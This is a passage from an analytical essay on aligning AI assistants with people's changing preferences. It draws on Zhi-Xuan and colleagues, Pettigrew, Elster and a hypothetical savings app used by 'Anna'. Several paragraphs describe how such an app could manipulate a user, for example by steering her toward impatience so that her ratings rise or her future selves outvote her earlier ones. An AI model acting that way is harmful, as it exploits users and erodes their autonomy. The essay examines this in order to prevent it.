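Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. Using informed preferences works when someone's preferences change because the person has learned something. But people also drift into new values, choose to cultivate them, or are transformed by an experience, and then the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

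*Position* (2026) applies a similar standard to AI systems in general. It argues that developers should align AI to what people aspire to on reflection, such as accuracy over flattery, rather than to their aggregated preferences. Someone still has to judge what those aspirations are, and a company that earned commission on instant cash offers would have a reason to conclude that an informed Anna would want one.

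### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Anna's app would then stop treating her preferences as its target, but would still use them as information. Similarly, a good human assistant learns what an employer likes, but doesn't act on every passing wish or try to optimise the employer's life.

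Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a system learning a single reward function, because people are usually willing to trade off price against quality.

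Their ideal assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It lets the person's values change without manipulating or restricting them. Anna's app might follow a published rule that it accepts small offers based on its latest estimate of her preferences, but never makes a long commitment soon after her choices have changed sharply. It would take the £65 but leave her pension alone until it had asked her again.

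This rule still uses an estimate of K, so somebody has to decide which estimate to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, but they treat that as separate from learning how to help given those preferences. Anna can read and dispute a published rule more easily than a number that the app has inferred about her.

The standards may need revising as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference data goes out of date as users and the world change. A standard that people once agreed on could go out of date too, and influence could have shaped their views when they agreed to it. Standards can also become an excuse for ignoring people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the standards appropriate to a role may sometimes override preferences to support people better. That could protect Anna from a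 predatory loan, or it could let the app overrule her whenever its designers disapproved of her choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to remove one incentive for manipulation. An assistant that adds up its scores across situations can raise its total by steering the user toward situations where high scores are easy. They propose an assistant that compares outcomes within a given sequence of situations but doesn't rank different sequences against each other. If this rule were extended to tastes, the app could compare two ways of serving a patient Anna, or two ways of serving an impatient one, but could not count the impatient Anna's higher ratings as a reason to make her impatient. They don't yet know how to build this into large systems.

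### Earlier and later selves

The app could also try to be fair to both Annas. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew started from a personal decision about whether to adopt a child. Someone who values being child-free may come to value parenthood after adopting, so it isn't obvious which values should guide the decision. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of selves with different values, and choosing by combining what those selves want.

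If the app gave both Annas equal weight, it would value the delayed £100 at about £68, halfway between its value to the earlier Anna (£77) and to the later one (£59), and would refuse the £65. It would accept only if the earlier Anna had less than about a third of the weight. This assumes that a pound means the same to both of them. The app should probably consider future Annas too. If half of her shift wears off every three days, hardly any of it will remain when the £100 arrives, which is a reason to wait. If the shift is permanent, Anna will stay impatient for much longer, which is a reason to give the later Anna's preferences more weight.

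Choosing the weights is hard. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can irrevocably commit now to giving money to charity when he retires. He currently wants to give it, but knows that by then he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit, but the theory sets no rational limits on how Fernando weights his different selves, so it also allows him not to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that splitting a person into selves ignores the practical unity that makes those selves one person. Anna makes plans and keeps promises over many years, and she does so as one person rather than as a series of unrelated selves.

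Counting selves also allows manipulation, because an app that made Anna permanently impatient would create many future selves whose votes could outweigh the patient Anna's. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that outside forces can change a person's values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for autonomy. So the app needs to account for how Anna became impatient before it counts the impatient Anna's vote.

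### A friend and a seller

Suppose a wise friend tells Anna that she has been putting off everything she enjoys, and she decides to stop waiting so much. Or a lender's salesperson keeps pressing her until she can't bear to wait for anything. In both cases her K might rise from 0.010 to 0.023, and her later choices could be identical, so the app could not tell from those choices alone which had happened.

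The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from exploiting flaws in a person's decision-making. Infante and colleagues object that this again assumes a flawless inner agent whom persuasion can reach and manipulation bypasses. But an observer can find a difference between the friend and the salesperson without knowing how Anna reasons. The friend would have given different advice if Anna had been deep in debt, while the salesperson would have pushed just as hard. Detecting this means comparing how each of them treats different people, so the app would need records of the influencer's behaviour as well as Anna's.

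Some researchers judge a change in preferences by how the person relates to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. This rightly allows people to change their minds. But a skilled salesperson can also make people feel that a new view is their own, so that feeling can't be enough on its own.

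A rule that influence is legitimate only if people notice it would be too strict. Many of the participants Thomas and colleagues asked had not noticed their choices changing. If that made the influence illegitimate, much of what we pick up from our friends would be illegitimate too.

The choice of learning method affects which preferences a learner tries to satisfy, even if its designers never discuss the question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that giving recent choices more weight suits legitimate changes of preference, while methods that resist noise suit random variation. A designer therefore has to know why people's preferences changed before choosing a method. If Anna's app gives her latest choices more weight, it will treat a change caused by the salesperson the same way as one caused by the friend.

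### Sour grapes

People's preferences can also change because of what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference and asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. If only satisfied wants counted, the fox would lose nothing by being kept from the grapes.

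Suppose the app's long-term accounts require a minimum deposit that Anna could never afford, and she gradually comes to feel that saving is pointless. Her choices and ratings will favour instant cash. If the app's designers aim to satisfy her current preference, they will have no reason to lower the minimum deposit, even though it produced that preference.

Not every adjustment to circumstances is like this. Elster contrasts the fox, whose preference changed without his noticing, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He calls this deliberate training character planning. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that the difference is instead in the result, because only character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. In a case of sour grapes, for example, Anna might dismiss saving for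 herself but still admire everyone she knows who saves.

Elster also suggested that adaptive preferences are reversible in a way that learned ones are not. If someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving back, the preference probably depends on where they live. But this test could misclassify Anna's preference as adaptive. In the Bayesian model, she would shift back after meeting several patient people, even though she was learning from evidence the whole time.

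The app could instead lower the minimum deposit, keep the accounts available to her for some months, and see what she chooses. If she still takes the cash, the lack of an alternative may have created her preference but no longer sustains it.
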